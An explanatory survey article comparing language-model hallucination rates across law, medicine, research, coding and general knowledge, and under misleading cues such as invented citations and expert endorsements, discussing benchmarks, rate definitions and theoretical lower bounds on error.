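# How hallucination rates in language models vary across knowledge domains and under misleading cues

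## What counts as a hallucination, a domain and a misleading cue

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. It sometimes produces false statements that are worded as fluently and firmly as true ones, and researchers call these hallucinations. How often this happens varies with the field of the question, such as law, medicine, science or general knowledge, and with what else the prompt contains, such as a citation of an article that does not exist. Published figures for both effects disagree, partly because studies that report a "hallucination rate" often count different errors and divide by different totals.

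*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) introduces FalseCite, a collection of false claims. One item pairs the question "What is water falling from the sky called?" with the wrong answer "erosion". A researcher can ask a model the question plainly, or can put an invented citation before the wrong answer, claiming that researchers at Science Magazine have evidence for it. A third option is to ask the plain question and add a line saying that a professor thinks the answer is erosion. The correct answer is "precipitation" in all three cases. If the model answers the plain question correctly but switches to "erosion" when the citation or the professor's opinion is added, the addition is the likely cause, though many models give varying answers even to the same prompt.

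### Four kinds of error

A hallucination is broadly a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, but researchers define the term differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and contrast them with an honest "I don't know". Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, note that the field has no single working definition. They define a hallucination as any statement without qualifying language that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. By this definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination if the model cites no adequate support for it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, emphasize confidence.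 They treat "I am not sure, but maybe erosion" as an expression of uncertainty, and only the flat answer "erosion" as a hallucination.

Definitions of hallucination also differ in what they compare a model's output with. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the material the model had access to, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter, called factuality. An output that conflicts with the training data is an extrinsic hallucination, and one that conflicts with the text in the prompt is an intrinsic hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date, but it matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination. In another, the model is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and is asked where the document says they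 took place. "Paris" is then a hallucination, even though the games were in Paris. Other researchers use "hallucination" for failures by either standard, and distinguish factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts this change in a short history of the definitions.

When a prompt contains a misleading cue, a reply can meet one standard and fail the other. If a model repeats "erosion" after the invented citation, its reply is consistent with the prompt but false. Studies of such cues generally score replies against the true answer, so they count this reply as an error.

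At least four different errors are called hallucinations. The most familiar is a false answer from memory, where the model gets a fact wrong even though nothing in the prompt is misleading. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

An invented reference is an entry for a work that does not exist, though parts of it may be genuine. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a pattern from earlier research in which real authors' names appear with fictitious titles. The invented citation in the erosion example is different because a researcher, not the model, made it up to test how the model responds.

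A question has a false premise when it takes something untrue for granted. For example, Bang and colleagues request information about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. According to *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model should abstain or correct the premise; if it describes the shop's collection of novels, it has hallucinated. *MultiHoax* (2025), a dataset of false-premise questions that require several steps of reasoning, distinguishes them from questions that are merely unanswerable, such as a question about a fact missing from a given document.

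The opposite error is denying a true claim. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attach invented citations to both true and false claims to test whether a citation can lead a model to reject a true one. For example, a model might dispute a prompt that states, with a made-up reference, that water falling from the sky is precipitation. FalseCite cannot detect this error because it contains only false claims. A model that rejected every claim with a citation would therefore get a perfect score on FalseCite, even though it would also reject every true claim that had a citation.

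### Abstention and the three hallucination rates

An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer, says that it does not know or asks for clarification. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and sorted replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. A reply is "not attempted" when it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, keeps the same three grades.

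The grades are less clear-cut than they look. One SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply is graded incorrect if it names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk probably scored too and apologizes for not being sure. Kim and colleagues would count a wrong answer with the same apology as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination. The grader, often another language model, can also misjudge a reply.

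After labeling the replies, the evaluator has to choose a denominator for the hallucination rate. For example, an invented model might get 50 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstain on 10. Here *r* is the number of right answers, *w* the number of wrong answers and *a* the number of abstentions. The table adds a second invented model, which gets 90 right and 9 wrong and abstains once.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | 50 right, 40 wrong, 10 abstentions | 90 right, 9 wrong, 1 abstention |
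|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | *w* / (*r* + *w* + *a*) | 40% | 9% |
| attempted answers | *w* / (*r* + *w*) | 44% | 9% |
| questions not answered correctly | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | 80% | 90% |

All of these denominators are in use. Wei and colleagues report "incorrect" answers as a share of all questions, which measures how often a question gets a false answer. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted answers and call the result the hallucination rate "when not refused"; Khurana and colleagues also leave refusals out of the denominator. This rate shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those with partially correct answers. Their rate measures how often a model guesses instead of holding back when it does not have the right answer.

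The second model in the table is far more accurate than the first and would give a user fewer than a quarter as many false answers. Yet it has a higher hallucination rate by the measure Jackson and colleagues use, because it guesses on nine of the ten questions it cannot answer. Both results are correct. But an 80% rate from one study and a 44% rate from another may describe exactly the same replies, in which case comparing the two percentages would show a difference where there is none.

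Abstention also depends on the instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell every model to answer only if it is confident, and they explain that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. When the format forces a choice among lettered options, a model cannot abstain, so the rates over all questions and over attempted answers are the same.

### Cues, baseline rate and lift

A misleading cue is anything in the prompt that points to a false answer or makes a claim seem better supported than it is. Examples include a false premise and a hint, given without evidence, that the answer is B. An authority cue attributes a claim to an expert, an institution or a publication. Authority cues are not always misleading, because the source may be right, and several experiments include correct endorsements for comparison.

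Researchers write authority cues in different ways. Mao and colleagues fill phrases such as "According to" or "Experts at" with names like the World Health Organization or The Wall Street Journal. They pair some of these sources with claims at random and match others to the topic to make the citation more believable. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) follow a multiple-choice question with a single line saying that a person of a certain rank thinks a certain option is the answer. For medical questions, the ranks are first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. The line gives no reasons and keeps the same form, so any difference in effect between the student and the physician comes from the title.

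*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) varies who endorses a wrong answer. In one prompt, a "verified source" gives the answer, while in another, the user claims to be a domain expert and is "pretty sure" of it. Comparing the two is useful because agreeing with a user, which researchers call sycophancy, may have a different cause from trusting a document.

A cue's effect is measured against the baseline rate, which is the hallucination rate on the same items with no cue in the prompt. Lift is the rate with the cue minus the baseline rate, in percentage points. Positive lift is called amplification, and negative lift is called suppression. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong without a cue and 35 wrong when an invented citation supports a false answer, the lift is 15 points. If another model goes from 20 wrong answers to 12 under the same citation, the lift is minus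 8 points. Suppression doesn't necessarily mean more right answers, because all eight missing errors could have become abstentions. Lift can understate a cue's effect when the baseline rate is already close to 0% or 100%, because the rate can't move much further in that direction.

Lift is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. In the example with 15 points of lift, the model answered 80 questions correctly at baseline. The cue might have turned 20 of those answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. The flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that the cue turns wrong, would then be 20 out of 80, or 25%. Kumar and Chopra use a version of this measure that counts a flip only when the model adopts the particular wrong answer in the cue. Mammen and colleagues instead report the change in accuracy. Their models must choose an option, so a 15-point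 loss of accuracy equals a 15-point rise in errors.

Baselines also differ in what they leave out. In Mammen and colleagues' design, the baseline prompt contains only the question and its options. The test prompt adds the hint and the expert together, so the change from baseline includes the effect of both. Mao and colleagues remove only the citation. Their baseline prompt still asserts the false answer, "erosion", so their lift measures what the citation adds to the effect of that assertion. Khurana and colleagues also keep the claim and remove the citation. A lift of 15 points therefore measures different effects in these designs, even for the same model.

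### A domain is usually a dataset

A domain is the field a question belongs to, but most experiments represent each field with a single dataset, and datasets word their items differently. In Khurana and colleagues' benchmark AuthorityBench, for example, the general-knowledge items are short declarative claims about Wikipedia content from a dataset called FEVER. The science items come from SciQ, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the medical items come from exam questions in MedMCQA. The researchers convert each science and medical question into a sentence of the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]". The law items come from CaseHOLD, whose fill-in-the-blank format yields statements that read as complete on their own.

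So a gap between general knowledge and law in such a benchmark might come from the subject, or equally from the sentence form, the difficulty of the exam or how someone chose the wrong answers. The same label can also mean different things. AuthorityBench uses "science" for school-science facts, while Mammen and colleagues use it for algebra problems.

Jackson and colleagues avoid much of this by using the same procedure for six domains. They automatically generate questions with short, exact answers from authoritative sources in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. This makes the format consistent, but a fact about contract law may not be as widely known as a fact about anatomy. Norman and colleagues want experts in each field to help design its benchmark from the start, which should make the questions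 more realistic but probably less similar across fields.

Researchers disagree about why hallucination rates differ between fields. Some hold that specialised fields draw more false answers because they demand expert knowledge. Others attribute the differences to how rarely a fact appears in the training text, how the question is worded and how readily the model answers instead of abstaining. Researchers also disagree about how models respond to authority cues. A model may defer to the named authority and wrongly answer a question it would otherwise have got right. Or it may treat the source as evidence, which is often reasonable because, as Kumar and Chopra point out, a reliable source can correct an error. In that case, a doubtful citation might make the model more careful.

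## The view that specialised fields draw more false answers

A correct answer in law or medicine often depends on a detail, such as which court decided a case or which patients a guideline exempts. A model can understand the subject in general and still get the detail wrong, while sounding just as confident. On this view, such gaps in expert knowledge are why specialised fields draw more false answers. Researchers have measured very high hallucination rates in several specialised fields, but most studied a single field or compared specialised fields with one another. A high rate in law doesn't by itself show that models do worse in law than in general knowledge.

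### Law

The best-known measurements in law date from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the rates are out of date. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models specific questions with checkable answers about random US federal court cases. The easy questions needed a single fact, such as which court decided the case or who wrote the opinion. Harder ones asked for the holding (the legal point the court settled) or whether two cases agreed. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

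The rate also varied by court. Models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts, where federal trials take place. They did better on prominent cases than on obscure ones, and their results differed between the regional circuits of the appeals system. This pattern fits the view that specialisation is to blame, since models made up answers more often as questions moved further into the everyday business of the courts. But few people write about district court rulings, so the same pattern would appear if models were simply less reliable on facts that rarely come up.

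Dahl and colleagues built false premises into some of their questions. For example, they asked why a judge had dissented from a ruling that the judge had joined, or what year the Supreme Court overruled a case that it never overruled. The models often accepted the premise and supplied a reason or a year. Accepting false premises is probably a more serious hazard in law than in trivia, because people with a legal problem often misunderstand the law slightly.

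Legal publishers now sell research tools that use retrieval: the program searches a library of real cases and statutes, then gives the model what it finds. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools in 2024 on about 200 legal questions. They counted a reply as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support its claims. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on 43%.

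Ask Practical Law AI's 17% hallucination rate is a share of all questions, including the more than 60% to which it gave incomplete answers. Among the fewer than 40% it fully attempted, its hallucination rate was above 40%. Lexis+ AI had the same rate over all questions but answered far more of them, so its rate over attempted answers was much lower.

Retrieval reduced false answers, but a model can still misread the right case. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step legal work, lists the ways this can happen. A model may conflate two legal concepts, distort the elements of a rule, ignore a proviso or attach the wrong legal effect. Few of these errors have a counterpart in a question about a capital city. They are perhaps the best reason to think that law is inherently harder for models, not just less familiar to them.

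### Four fields under one procedure

Fields are easier to compare when the questions and grading are much the same in all of them. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Most of the legal questions come from the set compiled by Magesh and colleagues. One is whether a witness may testify that a man accused of assault said, the night before, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A typical medical question is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer. A second model played the user and asked follow-up questions, so every conversation had three turns. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims in every field except coding.

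An automatic grader then looked up each cited source, in full text where it could, and checked that it existed as described and fully supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In one case, a model described the SimpleQA benchmark as covering diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The reference was correct, but the claim failed because SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

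The models came out between August and December 2025. "Thinking" in the table means that the model works through intermediate reasoning before it replies.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
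| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

These rates are high for models that were near the top of the field when Fan and colleagues tested them. They are also rates per cited claim, under a strict rule that counts partial support as failure. A reply can contain several such failures and still give sensible advice overall, so the 85.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 does not mean that the model was wrong about medicine that often.

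The coding column uses a different unit, the whole reply. The grader marked a reply as a hallucination if it contained even one package, import or function that does not exist. This is stricter than scoring each claim separately. If each reply makes five independent claims, and each claim has a 10% chance of being false, the rate per claim is 10%, but about 41% of replies (1 − 0.9⁵) contain at least one false claim. Even with the stricter unit, most models did better on coding than on law.

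Among the three fields whose rates are measured in the same unit, law had the lowest rate in all fifteen configurations without web search, by at least 18 points. This counts against a simple version of the view, since law is hardly less specialised than medicine. The source of the questions is a more likely explanation. Many of the legal questions resemble bar exam questions, which depend on rules that every law student learns. Fan and colleagues wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers, half of which had between 5 and 30 citations, and the medical questions from individual guidelines. It is easy to get a detail wrong when describing what one particular document contains. The 40-point gap between law and medicine for GPT-5 is therefore a difference between two question sets as much as between two fields.

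Web search reduced hallucination rates most in the fields where they were highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell by 56 points on medical guidelines and 54 on research questions, but by only 12 on legal cases, which then became its worst field by a small margin. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell by 25 points on medicine and 23 on research, but rose by 2 on law. In coding, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell by 16 points, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 3.

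A defender of the view could argue that the models went wrong in medicine because they had only part of the relevant knowledge, since access to the guidelines helped. On that reading, a specialised field draws more false answers when models rely on memory, and the excess shrinks when they can look things up. Law fits less well, because search helped little there. Legal errors may come more often from misapplying a rule than from not having the text, as the list in *LexAgentHallu* would suggest, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

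Factors other than the field changed hallucination rates by similar amounts. GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of its legal claims with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, though Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed between its settings. Within coding, GPT-5 failed on 28.7% of Python replies and 63.3% of Scala replies, a gap almost as wide as the one between law and medicine. Python is by far the more widely used language, so Fan and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because knowledge of Scala is more niche.

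The hallucination rate also changed over the course of a conversation. In law, research and medicine it rose from turn to turn, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn came back later. In coding the rate fell, probably because requests narrow from building something to fixing one function. The published figures are averages over three turns, so a single-turn test would have shown a smaller gap between coding and the other fields, and a longer conversation might well show a larger one.

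The benchmark has no general-knowledge questions, so it cannot show whether specialised fields draw more false answers than ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics. That is far below 92.8%, but the two tests use different questions and graders, and LongFact does not check whether cited sources support the claims.

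They also ran a smaller experiment to test whether hallucination depends on the field. It used 350 short questions about very obscure or invented things in the arts, geography, history, research and science. One was about the official elevation of Mount Everbriar, which does not exist. They concluded that hallucination did not seem to depend on the field. This counts against the view, and the uniform short format makes the comparison fairer in one respect than the main benchmark. But the experiment left out law, medicine and coding, where people most often claim a difference, and questions that almost nobody could answer may hide differences that ordinary questions would reveal.

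Model rankings also vary between fields. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests language models, found that no model led in all six domains of its AA-Omniscience benchmark. A gap between law and medicine in one model is therefore weak evidence of a similar gap in another.

There is less detail on newer systems. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for an August 2026 update of ChatGPT, describes three sets of prompts on which the company's models are especially likely to hallucinate. The first consists of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which OpenAI calls "high stakes". The second resembles everyday conversations that rely heavily on facts, and the third comes from conversations in which users had reported errors. A grading model with web access checked the replies for factual errors.

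GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger new model, made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller one, made over 60% fewer on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% fewer on the others. The ratio of the high-stakes error rate to the everyday rate was therefore about 57% (0.4/0.7) as large for Luna as for GPT-5.5 Instant. If GPT-5.5 Instant had made errors twice as often on professional questions as on everyday ones, Luna would make them about 1.1 times as often. OpenAI does not break the result down by field, and it warns that the prompts do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use. But a gap that changes this much between two models from the same company can't be a fixed property of law or medicine.

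### Medicine and medically trained models

Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that models with extra medical training hallucinated more often than general models. They tested seven general models and four medically trained ones on seven medical tasks. The median share of replies free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. If false answers in medicine came from a lack of medical knowledge, extra training on medical text should have reduced them.

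The strongest general models did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave replies free of hallucination 87.6% of the time with a plain prompt, and more than 97% of the time when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. Physicians traced between 64% and 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing facts. A model might correctly describe what a drug does and what a symptom means, but still conclude that the drug caused a symptom that began before the patient took it.

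Yubin Kim and colleagues conclude that safety in medicine comes from the broad knowledge and reasoning a model acquires in large-scale training, and that narrow medical tuning does not replace these. But their comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of tuning, because MedGemma, one of the medical models, is far smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and size may account for much of the difference. It would be better to compare each medical model with the general model it was built from.

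The study only partly supports the view that specialised fields draw more false answers. It supports the idea that medicine makes special demands, because piecing together a patient's history is harder than recalling a fact, but it weakens the idea that models give false answers because they lack expert knowledge. The study also has no general-knowledge questions, so its rates allow comparisons between models within medicine but not between medicine and other fields.

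### Invented references in research

References are a good place to look for hallucination in science because anyone can check whether a paper exists. In the research conversations of Fan and colleagues, 38.6% of claims by Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.1% of claims by GPT-5.2-thinking had a faulty reference when the models had no web search. With search, the figures fell to 7.0% and 6.4%. Not all of the faulty references were invented, since a real paper cited with the wrong details could also fail the strict grading.

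Misdescribing a real paper was much more common. Without search, 83.9% of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5 and 73.8% of those by GPT-5.2-thinking were not fully supported by the source they cited. With search, the figures were 29.5% and 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited the papers themselves more often. This may explain part of Claude's advantage with search, since an encyclopedia article is easier to read and to report correctly.

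In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, reported more than 100 invented references in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The company had checked some 4,800 accepted papers, so about 1% contained them.

Counts of invented references in published papers do not measure how often models hallucinate in each discipline. An invented reference is published only if an author uses a model to write it and fails to check it, and the reviewers miss it. Machine-learning researchers probably use language models more than historians do, so their papers would contain more invented references even if models hallucinated equally often in both fields. Calculating the hallucination rate would require knowing how many references models wrote in total, which finished papers do not show.

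### General questions against specialist ones

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) compared general and specialist questions directly, which most of the work described so far does not do. In May 2026 they put 142 factual questions to five open models: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They classed 78 of the questions as general and 64 as specialist. Among attempted answers, 34.0% were wrong on the general questions and 57.4% on the specialist ones. But 34 of the specialist questions come from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. A question such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds requires no expertise, and is hard because many people repeat the wrong answer.

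Before scoring any replies, Sadi and colleagues registered the prediction that every model would fail specialist questions at least 10 percentage points more often. The gap was between 21.0 and 25.1 points. Such a narrow range across five models from four companies makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of one system. However, all five models answered the same 142 questions, so their agreement provides little evidence that the gap would be similar with other questions.

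The two headline rates also include replies to deliberately incomplete questions. Sadi and colleagues asked each question twice, once in full and once without its subject. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models declined to answer the incomplete versions or asked for clarification about a third of the time, and otherwise guessed. On the complete questions alone, 28.9% of the general answers were wrong, compared with roughly 51% of the specialist answers when the specialist datasets are weighted by their number of questions. A gap of about 22 points therefore remains, and the incomplete versions mainly raised both rates.

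The results by dataset are more informative than the two totals. These are for the complete questions.

| Dataset | Class | Questions | Wrong among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | general | 59 | 18.4% |
| MMLU high-school geography | general | 19 | 64.4% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | specialist | 34 | 45.3% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | specialist | 28 | 58.3% |
| MMLU professional law | specialist | 2 | 55.6% |

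Sadi and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, without their answer options. This made 14 questions unanswerable because they were worded along the lines of "Which of the following". When the models tried to answer them anyway, they were wrong 91.8% of the time. Sadi and colleagues repeated the analysis without these questions, again with complete and incomplete versions together, and the gap grew slightly, with rates of 28.6% for general questions and 54.5% for specialist ones.

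The gap would remain without TruthfulQA, since the medical questions had a higher error rate than the misconceptions did. But the medical questions come from MMLU and the general ones would then come mostly from TriviaQA, so the comparison would be between exam questions stripped of their options and trivia written to stand alone. The closest comparison within one format is between MMLU geography and MMLU clinical knowledge, where the "general" subject had the higher error rate, at 64.4% against 58.3%. Broken questions inflate both figures, perhaps unequally, so they are weak evidence that geography is harder than medicine. They do show how much the result depends on which dataset represents general knowledge.

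Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that their general and specialist questions come from different benchmarks. In their statistical model, which allows for differences in difficulty between questions, the odds of a wrong answer are 7.4 times higher for specialist questions (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 21.3). The interval is wide because there are few questions and they vary greatly in difficulty. A narrower interval would give a more precise estimate of the gap between the two groups, but it would not show whether specialisation causes the gap.

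Two law questions are also too few to support any conclusion about law. A quarter of all the wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might", so the percentages are error rates, a slightly wider category than false statements presented as fact. A better test of the view would use equal numbers of general and specialist questions, written to one pattern and matched on how widely known the answers are.

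### Evidence from inside the models

Some researchers have looked for the source of hallucinations in a model's neurons, the numerical units that pass signals through its network. If false answers about law involved different neurons from false answers about general knowledge, that would suggest that the fields differ in more than the wording of their questions. Researchers usually train a simple classifier, a program that predicts whether an answer will be false from the activity of selected neurons while the model answers, and then test it on questions from another field.

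Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict hallucinations. They trained their classifier on general trivia questions, but it also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that do not exist. This suggests that hallucinations in different fields involve at least some of the same neurons, rather than a separate set for each field.

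If a classifier trained on trivia failed on law, the result would be harder to interpret. The classifier might have learned the style of short trivia answers, and it would then fail on long legal sentences even if the model went wrong in the same way in both fields. Testing it on trivia and law questions of the same length and format would help to show whether style caused the failure or the errors arise differently. Even if it still failed, that would only show that the errors arise differently, not that one field draws more of them, because a model can have separate neurons for legal and medical errors and still make both equally often.

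## The view that rarity, question form and readiness to answer explain the difference

A test of legal knowledge and a trivia quiz usually differ in more than their subject. The legal questions may concern facts that few people write about, and their wording may leave more room for error. A model may also be more likely to guess at one kind of question than the other. On this view, these differences explain most of the gap in hallucination rates between fields, and the subject is only a proxy for them.

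Error rates could differ between fields even if the field itself had no effect. Suppose a model gets 60% of rare facts and 10% of common facts wrong in every field. If rare facts make up 80% of a law test and 20% of a trivia test, the model will get 50% of the law test and 20% of the trivia test wrong. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of rare facts.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

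Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical argument that rarity is important. The argument is about base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained further to become assistants. It covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing Einstein's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's.

A training text might mention birthdays ten times, with Einstein's appearing five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two obscure people once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of a birthday that appears only once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It estimates how often a question will be about a birthday missing from the text. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Alan Turing devised this estimate, which becomes reliable when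 the text is large.

The singleton rate, the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data, indicates how many other birthdays are missing. A model has to guess a birthday it has never seen, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. With a singleton rate of 20%, it will therefore give a false answer to nearly 20% of birthday questions. The birthdays it gets wrong are not necessarily the ones that appear once.

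The exact result is a lower bound. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is no lower than

*s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and *m* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The term *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers it considers more than 1/*m* likely and the share those answers have in the training text.

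For birthdays, *m* is 364. If the singleton rate is 20% and there are 100 million training examples, the second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5 points, so a well-calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% here, so the bound is close to the lowest achievable error rate. But the bound weakens quickly with less data. It falls to about 8% with a million examples, and with 10,000 it is negative and so places no limit on the error rate.

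Calibration matters because a model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know". Such a model would match its training text poorly, since that text usually gives the birthday of the person discussed. Standard training rewards a close match, so it pushes *δ* towards zero and produces a model that guesses. Later training can change this behavior, so the bound does not apply to a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know".

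The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that questions come up as often in use as they do in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive, and it limits how much the argument can explain about law or medicine. Which court decided an obscure case is close to an arbitrary fact, but a lawyer can reason from a rule of evidence to whether it excludes a witness's statement. The bound could help to explain why models do badly on little-known district court cases, but it does not explain why they misapply a well-known rule.

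Kalai and Vempala published the first version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). This version did not cover questions or abstentions, but they suggested that it could explain why models hallucinate some types of fact more often than others. They assumed that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of this bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually rules nothing out, so Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to prevent this. The 2025 version of the bound gets stronger as the training text grows.

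Models also make errors unrelated to rarity. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models can also repeat false statements from their training text, and may repeat a popular misconception because it appears so often in that text.

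### Citation counts and invented authors

Researchers noticed the effect of rarity in much older models. Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that models struggled with facts that seldom appear in text, as *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Mallen and colleagues suggested the same year that limited exposure might explain weak performance in certain fields.

Zhong and colleagues tested the idea by giving models the title and year of a research paper and asking who wrote it. They used citation counts to estimate how often each paper appears in the training text, since most companies do not disclose that text. To check the estimate, they looked papers up on Google and in two large open collections of training text. Highly cited papers tended to appear more often in both.

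Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of which is a current model, on 9,108 papers from medicine, biology, chemistry, computer science, psychology, physics, materials science and mathematics. They divided each discipline into 13 citation levels and drew up to 100 papers from each level. The error rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. Rarely cited papers are also the norm, since half of the 1.92 million papers they sampled from had seven citations or fewer.

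These rates count missing authors as well as invented ones. If a paper has three authors and the model gives two of them plus one invented name, one of the four names is missing and one is invented. The error rate is therefore 50%, although only a third of the names in the reply are invented. Zhong and colleagues also calculated the share of invented names, which followed the same trend.

The trend was the same for all three models and in all eight disciplines. This is good evidence that rarity matters within a field, at least for names. It does not show that a rarely cited chemistry paper and an equally rarely cited psychology paper are equally hard. Citation counts may also reflect other things that help a model, such as a famous author.

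Zhong and colleagues could also tell how well known the paper was from the internal activity of some open models before the models began to answer. A model may therefore contain information that would help determine when to abstain, even if it goes on to produce an invented name.

### Open questions and lists of options

The form of a question can change the error rate even when the fact stays the same. In a further test, Zhong and colleagues let models choose a paper's authors from a list. They concluded that most failures on little-known papers came from difficulty retrieving the names rather than a complete lack of knowledge. Some of the improvement could come from clues in the options, since a model may recognise which names are plausible for a given subject.

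A theorem by Kalai and colleagues about multiple-choice questions is consistent with this. Suppose a model uses its own probabilities to tell valid answers from invalid ones, and half of the examples are valid. If the best model of a given type misjudges a share *q* of the examples, and each question has one right answer among *C* options, the error rate on the questions is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*)*q*. If *q* is 20%, this minimum is 20% for two options, 30% for four and 39.6% for a hundred. An open question is like a question with very many options. The comparison is only rough, because changing the options would normally change *q* too.

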